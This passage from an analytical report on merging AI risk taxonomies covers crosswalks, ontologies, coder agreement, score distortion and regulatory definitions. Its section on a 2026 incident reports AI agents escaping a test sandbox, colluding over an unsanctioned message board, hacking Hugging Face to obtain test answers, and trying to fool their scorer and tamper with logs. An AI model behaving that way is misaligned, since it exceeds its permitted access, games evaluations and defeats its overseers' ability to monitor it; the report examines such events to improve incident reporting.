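NIST (2025) lists a crosswalk of this simple kind between its AI Risk Management Framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. The crosswalk links the function "Govern" to clauses of the standard on leadership, resources and other matters. It links the clause on understanding the organization and its context to both "Govern" and "Map", but doesn't show whether the clause meets all or only some of either function's requirements. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, staff check that submissions reflect NIST's framework accurately, link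 to a free resource and don't advertise a product. This check is much less rigorous than having a second expert make the same links independently.

### Why chains of close matches drift

If category A matches B and B matches C, W3C allows the inference that A matches C only when both matches are exact. It excludes close matches to avoid what it calls "compound errors".

IBM's database contains a good example. It records a close match between each category in this chain and the next:

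1. "Hate", from the safety benchmark AILuminate
2. "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", from NIST
3. "Toxic output", from IBM
4. "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content", from NIST

The last category covers imagery, including sexual images of children and fake sexual images of adults. Someone who followed the chain would treat a racist slur and a fake nude photograph as the same risk. A single NIST taxonomy also lists the second and fourth categories separately.

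Drift can be large even when each match is good. Suppose each of the four categories covers 100 cases and shares 80 of them with the next. The first and third may share only 60 cases, and the first and fourth only 40. With exact matches, one wrong match can affect every category connected to it, because software can carry exact matches along a chain.

Comparing every pair of taxonomies directly would avoid chains, but nine taxonomies need 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 crosswalks, and the Repository's 74 documents would need 2,701. Linking each document to a central taxonomy would take only 73 if the central one is among the 74. But any comparison between two of the others then relies on the central taxonomy and can match categories with different meanings. For example, two categories may both be narrower than "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", with one about plagiarism and the other about blackmail.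 The central taxonomy can suggest matches, but someone should still read the two original definitions before treating the categories as equivalent.

### How IBM makes and checks its links

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a database, now called AI Atlas Nexus, that links nine taxonomies. A user can describe a planned system, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms, and a language model suggests relevant risks. If the user selects "Confabulation", the program shows its definition, related risks in other taxonomies, possible safeguards and benchmarks. The November 2025 version contained 556 risks, but this count includes the Repository's causal options, such as "AI" and "Other", which are not dangers.

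Contributors can link risks by hand or have software propose links. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* describes two automatic methods, which it labels experimental. One searches for risks with similar embeddings, and the other prompts a language model to assess whether two risks might be related. Contributors then check the proposals, a step that IBM calls "essential". The file format can record the type of match, the method used, the author, the date and a comment, so later readers can trace the origin of a questionable link.

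Some of the database's links are questionable. It lists AILuminate's "Violent Crimes" as related to OWASP's category for disclosing sensitive information, and "Harassment", from Google's content filter ShieldGemma, as related to relying too much or too little on AI. Leaked information could help someone commit a violent crime, but almost any two risks are connected that loosely. The database also lists AILuminate's "Hate" as both a close and a related match for the same NIST category. W3C's rules allow this combination, but it leaves users unsure how similar the categories are.

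Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to their demonstration and positive informal feedback, but not how often the links are correct. A simple test would be to mix a few hundred randomly chosen links with unlinked pairs and ask outside experts to choose a match type for each pair without seeing IBM's choice.

### Recording causes and harms separately

An ontology goes further than a crosswalk. It formally describes types of things and the relations between them, in a way that software can search and check. Vejsbjerg and colleagues based their concept of risk on AIRO, an ontology described in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, together with a more detailed vocabulary called VAIR.

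AIRO separates the source of a risk, the risk itself, its direct consequence and its impact on people or the environment. This helps when categories look like duplicates but describe different stages of one chain of events. One of the project's examples is Uber's face-recognition check for drivers, which closed the accounts of people it twice failed to recognize, many of them from ethnic minorities. A weakness in the system could be the source, a failed identification the risk, the closed account the consequence, and the driver's loss of income the impact. The categories "inaccuracy", "unfair dismissal" and "economic harm", each from a different taxonomy, could all describe this case, and AIRO can link them without treating them as synonyms.

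The separation also lets a company use both definitions of risk. AIRO defines a consequence by its effect on objectives, as the ISO standards do, and an impact by its effect on people, society or the environment, which is closer to the AI Act's definition. A company can record a lawsuit as a consequence and a wrongful dismissal as an impact.

AIRO takes its definitions from the AI Act, or from ISO standards where the Act has none, and records the source of each. AIRO and VAIR were both revised as seven versions of the Act appeared. VAIR has 402 classes, including 44 sources of risk but only five types of impact, so it can describe causes in much more detail than harms. It also keeps some uses of AI that legislators removed from the Act's final list of high-risk applications, so anyone using it to check compliance should compare it with the current law.

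The project's creators used software to check the ontologies for logical contradictions and common design errors, and tested whether the ontologies could answer a set of questions they had written in advance. They also described three cases: the Uber system, a Spanish police tool for predicting domestic violence, and an invented exam-monitoring program. A separate community group accepted concepts from both resources into its Data Privacy Vocabulary after discussion.

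These checks give good evidence that the structure works, but they don't show that two people working independently would describe an incident in the same way. For example, Spanish police officers could raise the tool's risk scores but mostly trusted them despite warning signs. One person might classify the resulting harm under inaccurate predictions and another under overreliance. AIRO can record both, but only if the person entering the case thinks to include them.

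Of the 63 works citing AIRO that its creators analyzed, 22 reused the ontology, compared with 8 of 58 for VAIR. People seem to find a small shared structure like AIRO easier to adopt than a long list of categories like VAIR. Only two studies had reused AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary, so being part of an established standard has not yet increased its use much.

### Testing categories with outside coders

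Whether someone merges or links, the definitions should lead different people to the same answer. To test this, two people who didn't write the taxonomy classify the same entries separately, using only the definitions. The share on which they agree is easy to calculate but misleading, since they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

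Suppose two coders sort the same 100 entries into four categories, and each puts 40% in the first, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth. If they chose at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 of the entries. If they actually agree on 80 entries, kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.71, which means they achieved 71% of the possible improvement on chance.

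The correction matters most when one category is very common. If there are two categories and both coders put 90% of the entries in the same one, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The same 80% agreement then gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of agreement between coders. The 95% interval around a kappa of 0.71 runs from about 0.60 to 0.83 with 100 entries, and from about 0.66 to 0.77 with 400. A random sample of the Repository would contain very few entries on rare subjects such as AI welfare, so the tester should draw some from every subdomain. The tester should also report which categories the coders confuse, because overall agreement can be high even when coders can't tell two of the categories apart.

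A high kappa doesn't rule out duplicates. Two coders could agree perfectly by putting every entry that contains the word "hallucination" in one category and every entry that contains "confabulation" in another. Removing the original labels before the test prevents this. Two coders who understand the definitions will still sometimes disagree if an entry belongs in two categories and they may choose only one, so they should be able to select more than one.

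Published reliability figures for AI incident taxonomies seem rare. The closest substitute is a test by Rao and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's labels matched human labels for 83% of Repository entries. If the model and the people both used the seven domains in roughly the Repository's proportions, chance agreement would be about 0.17 and kappa about 0.79. This is encouraging for the broad domains, but the test used short descriptions of risks, and news reports of incidents are often messier. The test also doesn't show whether two people would agree on the 24 subdomains, where most of the difficult boundaries are.

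### Merge, split, rename, link or leave alone

The following procedure combines NIST's advice on mapping with a test on concrete cases. It applies to one pair of categories at a time.

1. Write down who will use the result and what they will decide with it.
2. For each category, state the hazard, its cause, the harm and who suffers it. If one category is a hazard and the other is a harm that can follow from it, link them as related and stop.
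3. Check whether either category combines problems that need different safeguards. If it does, and the user needs to tell them apart, split it and continue with the parts.
4. Collect cases, including borderline ones. Ask at least two outside coders whether each case belongs to the first category, the second, both or neither. If they often disagree, clarify the definitions and try again with new cases.
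5. If the categories share no cases, leave them alone. If one contains the other, link them as broader and narrower. If they partly overlap, link them as intersecting.
6. If they share nearly all their cases, compare their safeguards and tests. Merge them if the same ones work for both, and otherwise link them as a close match.
7. Rename any category whose label doesn't fit its definition, or whose name could lead readers to confuse it with a different one.
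8. Record the reason, the date and the version of each taxonomy, and repeat the comparison when a definition changes.

Only the owner of a taxonomy can merge, split or rename its categories. Anyone else can make these changes in their own copy, or record links between its categories and those of other taxonomies.

AI Atlas Nexus, for example, records IBM's "Toxic output" and NIST's "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" as a close match. A company that offers both a chatbot and an image generator might want to know whether one set of safeguards covers both categories.

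IBM's definition covers models that produce hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content, and focuses mainly on harm to people who interact with the model. NIST's covers harmful imagery becoming easier to produce and access. The victim of a fake sexual image, for example, may never have used the system. Both categories describe harmful content, so one is not simply a hazard and the other the harm it causes.

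At step 3, the company has a reason to split IBM's category in its own copy, because a filter for abusive text won't stop the image generator from producing a fake nude. A company with only a text chatbot wouldn't need that split. The table shows how some cases fit the two original definitions, though outside coders would have to confirm these answers.

| Case | IBM's "Toxic output" | NIST's "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" |
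|---|---|---|
| A chatbot uses a racial slur | Yes | No, because it is text |
| A chatbot swears at a user | Yes | No, because it is text |
| An image generator makes a fake nude of a real person | Yes | Yes |
| An image generator shows a real person in a degrading but non-sexual scene | Unclear | Yes |
| A search tool makes existing fake nudes easier to find | No, because the model didn't produce them | Yes |

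The categories partly overlap, so the company should record them as intersecting instead of as a close match. If it splits IBM's category, it should compare the part on obscene images with NIST's category again. That part is a better match, but it still excludes the search tool. The word "content" appears in NIST's label where its definition has "imagery", so the company could list the category as "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Imagery" and keep NIST's original name beside it.

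## What would consolidation change for evaluation and governance?

Merging or splitting categories changes every figure that someone calculates from them, even if the AI models stay the same. Suppose an evaluator tests two models in four categories and records the share of tests that each model passes:

| | Fraud | Scams | Privacy | Hate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
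| Model B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.700 |

Model A has the higher average. But if "fraud" and "scams" are two names for one category, the evaluator should count it only once. A's average then falls to (0.90 + 0.50 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.667, and B's rises to (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.733. A buyer who chooses by average score would switch from A to B, even though both models' answers are the same as before.

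The ranking changes because the duplicate gives fraud half the weight in the average, and merging reduces that to a third. If privacy and hate are weighted equally, A leads whenever fraud gets more than about 45% of the weight, so merging doesn't prove that B is safer. A bank that worries mainly about fraud could give it 60% of the weight and choose A, by 0.76 to 0.68. But the bank would have chosen that weight itself, whereas a buyer who averages the four original categories leaves the weights to whoever wrote the list.

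A's developer could exploit this by persuading the evaluator to add "deception" as a third name for the same tests. Fraud would then have that 60% weight, and A's average would rise to 0.76 without any new safety work.

Duplicates also make an average look more precise than it is. If each score has a standard error of 0.04 and the errors are independent, the average of four scores has a standard error of 0.020. But if the fraud and scam scores come from the same prompts, they have the same errors, and the standard error of the average is about 0.024.

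### Coverage, cost and pooled results

Duplicate categories can also distort claims of coverage. Suppose a taxonomy has ten categories, three of which are names for fraud, and a developer tests six categories, including those three. It can claim 60% coverage. Merging the three leaves eight categories, of which the developer has tested four, or 50%. If it had tested six categories but none of the three, merging would have raised its coverage to 75%. Splitting an ambiguous category can also expose a gap, for instance if a developer has tested "privacy" only by checking whether its model leaks training data.

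Each duplicate can also take up time and money if it leads to another test. Developers can comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, contains the rules for the most advanced models. For most severe risks and most evaluation methods, the chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for designing, running and analyzing an evaluation. A company that treats one risk as two could therefore spend weeks of staff time on a second evaluation and learn little from it. The possible saving is smaller than the number of duplicates suggests, because the Code doesn't require companies to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

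A second test of the same risk can reduce measurement error or catch failures that the first misses. A company can merge two categories and still keep both tests.

Consolidation would also help people who combine results from several studies. Suppose two studies each give a model 100 questions and find that it invents an answer to 20% of them, but one calls this "hallucination" and the other "confabulation". Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A reviewer who recognizes that both studies measured the same thing can combine them and reduce the margin to about 5.5 points, but one who searches for only one term will miss half the evidence.

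Combining studies that share only a label does more harm. If one "privacy" study finds that a model leaks personal data in 5% of tests and another finds that it helps stalkers in 45%, the average is 25%. That figure describes neither problem, but it can look better established than either result because it draws on more tests.

### Five vocabularies for severe risks

Governments attach legal duties to some risk categories, so a category's definition can determine what a company has to do. The Code names four "specified systemic risks" that companies must always consider. California's SB 53 has one main category, "catastrophic risk" (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI has 12 categories, many of them about everyday harms.

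OpenAI uses one vocabulary in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the Code and SB 53, and another in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes its own approach to severe risks.

| Document | Main categories | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties |
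| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with such weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control | Binding |
| NIST's 2024 guidance | 12 risks, including weapons information, information security, confabulation, data privacy and environmental impacts | Voluntary |
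| OpenAI's governance framework | The same four names as the Code | SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow it |
| OpenAI's preparedness framework | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Company policy |

The governance framework's definitions of cyber offence and weapons risks follow the Code almost word for word, and this shared vocabulary lets a regulator compare them easily. But its definition of "loss of control" combines the Code's idea that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model with the parts of SB 53 about evading control and about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

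This merger leaves autonomous cyberattacks without an obvious place. SB 53 lists them with those crimes, but OpenAI leaves them out of its definition of loss of control. Its definition of cyber offence is about "enabling" attacks, which suggests a person using the model. The framework's highest level of cyber risk does include attacks without human intervention, so OpenAI probably means to put them there, but readers have to infer this.

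The same words also refer to very different amounts of harm. The governance framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as an example of "severe harm". In the preparedness framework, the term means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least a hundred, so "severe harm" is a jingle within one company. OpenAI acknowledges that its preparedness framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The governance framework's example also counts only deaths as casualties, while SB 53 includes serious injuries. An accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's threshold but not the casualty threshold in the governance framework's example.

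A shared name doesn't mean that a company can measure the risk. The governance framework covers all four of the Code's specified risks by name, but it has no risk levels for harmful manipulation and calls most of those for loss of control "exploratory". For weapons, OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The preparedness framework's narrower name, "Biological and Chemical capabilities", describes this work more accurately than the broad legal category does.

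The Code has helped keep manipulation on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its preparedness framework in April 2025. It argues that companies can address this risk better by monitoring how people use a model than by testing it before release. But the governance framework includes harmful manipulation because it follows the Code's categories.

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to cover both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones. A single term is convenient for a company that must comply with both sets of rules, but the rules apply to different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, while the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would exceed only the EU threshold.

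NIST's guidance has the opposite problem, because it puts two risks under one name. Its "information security" category covers both AI that makes cyberattacks easier and attacks on AI systems themselves. The Code separates them, listing cyber offence as a risk and the protection of models as a set of security measures.

California's legislators also merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk" while drafting SB 53, according to a State Assembly analysis. This combined a hazard with the harm that might follow from it. The final law partly restores the distinction by requiring large developers to explain how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

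Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, an ambiguous term in a framework can become a legal problem. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the accusation.

### One break-in, several labels

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these labels matter in practice. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that on July 16 the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in a closed environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to the test.

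METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, later investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, 700 of them joined the attack.

Descriptions of the event differ. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, treats it as a problem of control and containment. Greenblatt emphasizes how the agents cooperated to cheat. OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference in August, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that these change how the case should be classified.

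Each description fits part of the event. The table compares four labels and shows what each would require under the Code and SB 53.

| Label | How well it fits | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Agents attacked another company, but nobody was using them for that purpose | First report within five days, if the breach was serious | Report within 15 days, but only if the attack caused catastrophic harm |
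| Loss of control | Agents left the test environment and did things nobody had told them to do, but OpenAI may still have been able to shut them down | No deadline for this label, since deadlines depend on the harm | Report within 15 days, but only if someone died or was injured |
| Multi-agent risk | Agents shared information and worked together | Consider collusion and interaction between AI systems when identifying risks | No such category |
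| Security failure | The test environment did not contain the agents | Strengthen containment, and report within five days if the breach was serious | Report within 15 days, but only if someone gained access to a model's weights (its internal numbers) or altered or stole them, and death or injury followed |

The labels describe different aspects of the attack, so choosing only one would lose information. "Cyber offence" describes what the agents did to Hugging Face, "loss of control" describes their relation to OpenAI, and "multi-agent risk" describes how they worked together. The failure of the test environment helps explain how the attack was possible.

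The AI Risk Repository also has several categories that could apply. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" fits well because its definition includes reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task as intended. "Multi-agent risks" fits the cooperation between agents. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" fits less well despite its name, because it belongs to the domain for malicious actors and no person ordered this attack. An analyst who searched only that category for AI cyberattacks could miss the case.

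Under NIST's guidance, "information security" could cover both the attack and the failed containment. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to report either one.

### Why a better label would not have triggered a report in California

Under California's SB 53, the duty to report depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", not on the name of the risk. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also be evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

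Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all these conditions. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Greenblatt has since reported that agents tried to trick the program that scored them and to tamper with logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The condition about catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

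The exception for evaluations is also open to dispute. It covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading therefore fits the law's text better than the account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

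State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Mission Local reports that an official from the governor's emergency services office said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A developer can therefore classify an event once for all three states, which saves work in the way supporters of consolidation hope. But if an event such as a break-in falls outside the definition, it falls outside in all three states.

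### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

EU law has a broader reporting duty, but people disagree about whether it applied to this incident. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Küsters points out that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

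OpenAI informed the European Commission before making the incident public (Foo, 2026). By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of how the EU will enforce its rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases.

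"Serious incident" is ambiguous. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's list of reporting deadlines adds serious cybersecurity breaches. A breach that harms no one's health or property may therefore be a serious incident under the Code, but its status under the Act could depend on whether it violated someone's rights. The Code gives priority to the Act's definition if the two conflict.

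Two other cases show how uncertain the boundary is. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about the "RubyGems" security incident but had not filed a formal report. It adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI did file a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki to message one another. The two incidents may have differed in legally relevant ways, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI applied the rules inconsistently.

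If the five-day deadline did apply to the Hugging Face break-in, calling it "loss of control" instead of "cyber offence" would not have changed the date. The Code sets its deadlines by outcome:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of fundamental-rights law

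Risk labels matter more before an incident, when a company decides what to test. A company that considers only malicious hackers will look for requests from them, while one that considers loss of control will check whether its own test environment can contain the model. The Code treats collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk, not as a specified risk, so a company could assess loss of control and still pay little attention to whether its agents can communicate with one another. The European Commission refers to the Code's lists of such sources in its preliminary explanation of how the rules cover AI agents.

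### Reporting facts instead of choosing a label

Recording facts in separate fields can avoid much of this trouble in incident reports. The Code already requires reports to include the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model involved. With separate fields, an analyst could find the Hugging Face case by searching for cyberattacks, containment failures or cooperation between agents, without guessing which label someone had chosen.

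In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents that works similarly. Its 29 criteria let countries collect comparable information while keeping their own laws. The framework builds on an earlier OECD scheme, described in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, that classifies AI systems separately by the people and environment affected, the economic context, the data, the model and the task.

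Common fields don't settle which events to report. A harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, classifies actual harm as a "harm event" and reasonably possible harm as a "harm issue". SB 53 mostly requires reports of actual harm. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. However, it calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

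Arnold and Llerena propose that laws require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or show a failure of safety measures. The Hugging Face break-in would meet all of these criteria, whether one called it cyber offence or loss of control. Arnold and Llerena also argue that laws should not require developers to prove deception or greater catastrophic risk before reporting, since reports are supposed to help establish such facts. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, ideally with independent researchers.

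With broader reporting, companies would have to document more events, and officials would have to find the important ones among them. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent incidents and a short initial notice when a full report would get in the way of responding to the incident.

OpenAI says it already uses a broad definition of safety incidents internally and then checks whether each incident meets the legal criteria for reporting. This is sensible for a company that works under several laws, because it can keep one set of records and apply each law's test to them. However, outsiders see only the incidents that meet a legal test or that the company decides to publish.

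### Official support for shared terms

Governments have called for common terminology for several years. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, said in its joint roadmap on AI that "shared terminologies and taxonomies are essential", in a passage Slattery and colleagues quote. The Council wanted the US and EU to manage risk in compatible ways. Its statement is a policy goal rather than a finding that common terms improve safety.

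Standards could add to the ambiguity before they resolve it. The EU is relying on technical standards to explain in detail how companies can comply with the AI Act, but *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* warns that the standards' terminology may not fully match the Act's. A company could then follow a standard's definition of a term that the Act uses differently.

SB 53 has a more limited way to avoid duplicate work. California may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer could then comply with one rule instead of two, and neither government would have to change its vocabulary. This resembles a close match in a crosswalk, except that California must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

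### Measured benefits and asserted ones

The effect of removing duplicates on an average can be calculated, but most other benefits that people attribute to shared AI risk taxonomies are reasonable predictions. Slattery and colleagues argue that a common understanding can reduce confusion and make studies easier to compare. They cite two earlier works in support but don't measure either effect. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that separate efforts to manage AI risks may duplicate work and create confusion about which rules apply, but they don't estimate how much work is wasted.

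Medicine has better evidence, since doctors have used shared classifications for much longer. In the 1960s, hospitals in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than hospitals in London. When researchers on the US-UK Diagnostic Project assessed patients in both cities with the same interview and definitions, most of the difference disappeared, because much of it had come from how doctors used the word "schizophrenia". An AI regulator comparing how many "loss of control" incidents two countries report could similarly mistake a difference in how they use the term for a difference in how many incidents occur.

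A shared vocabulary can also change decisions. In a 2002 study, Berg and colleagues trained American radiologists to use BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary for describing breast X-rays. After the training, the radiologists agreed more closely with experts and recommended biopsies for more of the cancers, but also for more harmless lesions. The training may have improved their skills in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the vocabulary.

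Common definitions don't guarantee agreement, though, because some categories can be much harder to apply consistently than others. In field trials of DSM-5, the American psychiatric diagnostic manual published in 2013, two clinicians separately assessed the same patients using the manual. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression.

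These studies make it plausible that a shared AI taxonomy could improve agreement, but they don't show by how much. Doctors can examine the same patient or X-ray, while regulators often have to classify an AI incident from a company's incomplete account. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving two groups of officials the same incident descriptions, with one group using the existing legal texts and the other a common set of definitions. The researchers could then compare how often officials in each group agreed on whether a company had to report, and how often they missed an incident that the law covered.

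Official statistics will also provide some evidence. From January 1, 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A low number could mean that few serious incidents occurred, or that the legal definition excluded most of them. To tell which, researchers would need a count of the incidents that companies recorded internally but did not have to report.

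## What could merging taxonomies lose?

Merging two categories can hide a harm that is getting worse. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports of psychological harm in a year, 900 from people who feel addicted to its chatbot and 100 from people grieving because the company changed or withdrew it. The next year, reports of addiction fall to 720 and reports of grief double to 200. If the company has merged the two categories, it sees only that total reports fell from 1,000 to 920 and may conclude that its users are better off.

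Some psychologists defend the growth of measures and constructs because they worry about similar losses. Their arguments only partly apply to AI risks, because some are about the number of tests and others are about the number of names.

### The case for many measures

Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, start from two premises. The first is that a measure is valid only for a particular context. A questionnaire for adults may need different wording for children or for speakers of another language. The second is that theories change, and several theories can share one label. Psychologists have proposed several theories of psychopathy, for example, and no single questionnaire represents them all.

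They expect measures to compete, with researchers abandoning the weaker ones. Their best example is general mental ability, which may have more tests than any other psychological construct. Because so many different ones agree, psychologists have good reason to think the tests measure the same thing. Varied measures also help with replication, because a finding that disappears when someone slightly rewords the questionnaire was probably fragile.

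These examples don't show that having two names for one thing is useful. General mental ability has many tests but only one name. The psychopathy example supports splitting an ambiguous label, which is also a form of consolidation.

Iliescu and colleagues were replying to Elson and colleagues, who want journals to enforce common standards and who found that researchers use most measures only once or twice. That finding alone doesn't refute the case for variety, since Iliescu and colleagues expect most new measures to disappear quickly or serve special purposes. But they also expect some to become widely used, and nearly all the widely used tests in Elson and colleagues' data come from clinical psychology.

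Researchers also have not agreed on common measures over time. In *Author Correction*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2024) fixed a calculation error and changed their statement that fragmentation in the literature was growing to say it had stayed about the same. *A Fragmented Field* later reported growing fragmentation. It is therefore unclear whether the problem is getting worse, but neither analysis found the convergence that competition should produce.

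Iliescu and colleagues defend new measures only when enough evidence supports them, and that evidence is often missing. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (2026) examined a sample of studies from Many Labs, a series of projects that repeat published experiments in many laboratories, along with the original experiments, and found that researchers rarely reported evidence that their measures were reliable or valid. Some measures also appear to duplicate one another. According to *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (2026), one general factor captures most of the variation across 34 common measures of people's relationships, although a shared reliance on self-report could explain part of that.

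### Have researchers overlooked jingles?

Hartman argues that psychologists look mainly for jangles (different names for the same construct) because factor analysis and similar tools detect them well. Researchers who see the problem as redundancy will tend to merge constructs, and some of those mergers will remove real distinctions. Hartman would rather clarify what each construct means than reduce the number of constructs.

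The evidence consists of examples, such as "organizational justice", which covers fair outcomes, fair procedures, respectful treatment and honest explanations. An employer who pays fairly but never explains decisions could get the same middling overall score as one who explains everything but pays badly.

Wortha, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education*, consider jingles less serious than jangles, because researchers can often resolve them with more precise terms. The example of organizational justice partly supports this view, since its four kinds already have separate names. But more precise terms help only after someone has noticed the ambiguity. Khan and Hadfield-Menell, for example, discovered how little "privacy" scores agree only by testing models on several benchmarks.

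Bowling and colleagues, who want a moratorium on new constructs, accept that proliferation can help when a topic is new. After researchers introduced "counterproductive work behavior", for example, they stopped counting the avoidance of overlong lunch breaks as good citizenship at work and moved it to the new construct. Gig work has led to constructs for how fairly algorithms treat workers. Bowling and colleagues think that in a mature field such benefits no longer justify the costs, one of which is that confused managers turn to consultants whose advice is clear but poorly supported. The argument continues in SIOP's *June 2026 IOP issue now available* (2026), the contents list of a journal issue with nine commentaries on their proposal. (SIOP is the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology.)

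If a field's stage matters this much, new categories are easier to justify in AI risk research than in research on job attitudes. Most AI risk taxonomies are only a few years old, and the systems they describe are still changing.

### Three responses to overlapping categories

Wortha and colleagues describe three ways to deal with overlapping constructs, using conscientiousness, grit and self-control as an example. Self-control means resisting impulses and distractions, while conscientiousness also includes orderliness and a sense of duty. Measures of all three rely on much the same behavior.

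**Researchers can pick the best construct** by comparing the three and keeping whichever is most useful or valid overall. Wortha and colleagues doubt that this often identifies a clear best construct, because each has some evidence in its favor. A narrow measure also tends to predict its own task better than a broad one does, so the best choice can depend on the task.

Researchers can organize their work around a problem, such as how to help students manage their behavior. All three constructs can then be tools. A teacher might think about self-control when a student keeps looking at a phone, and about grit when a student abandons a long project. The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to find out whether two of the tools are the same.

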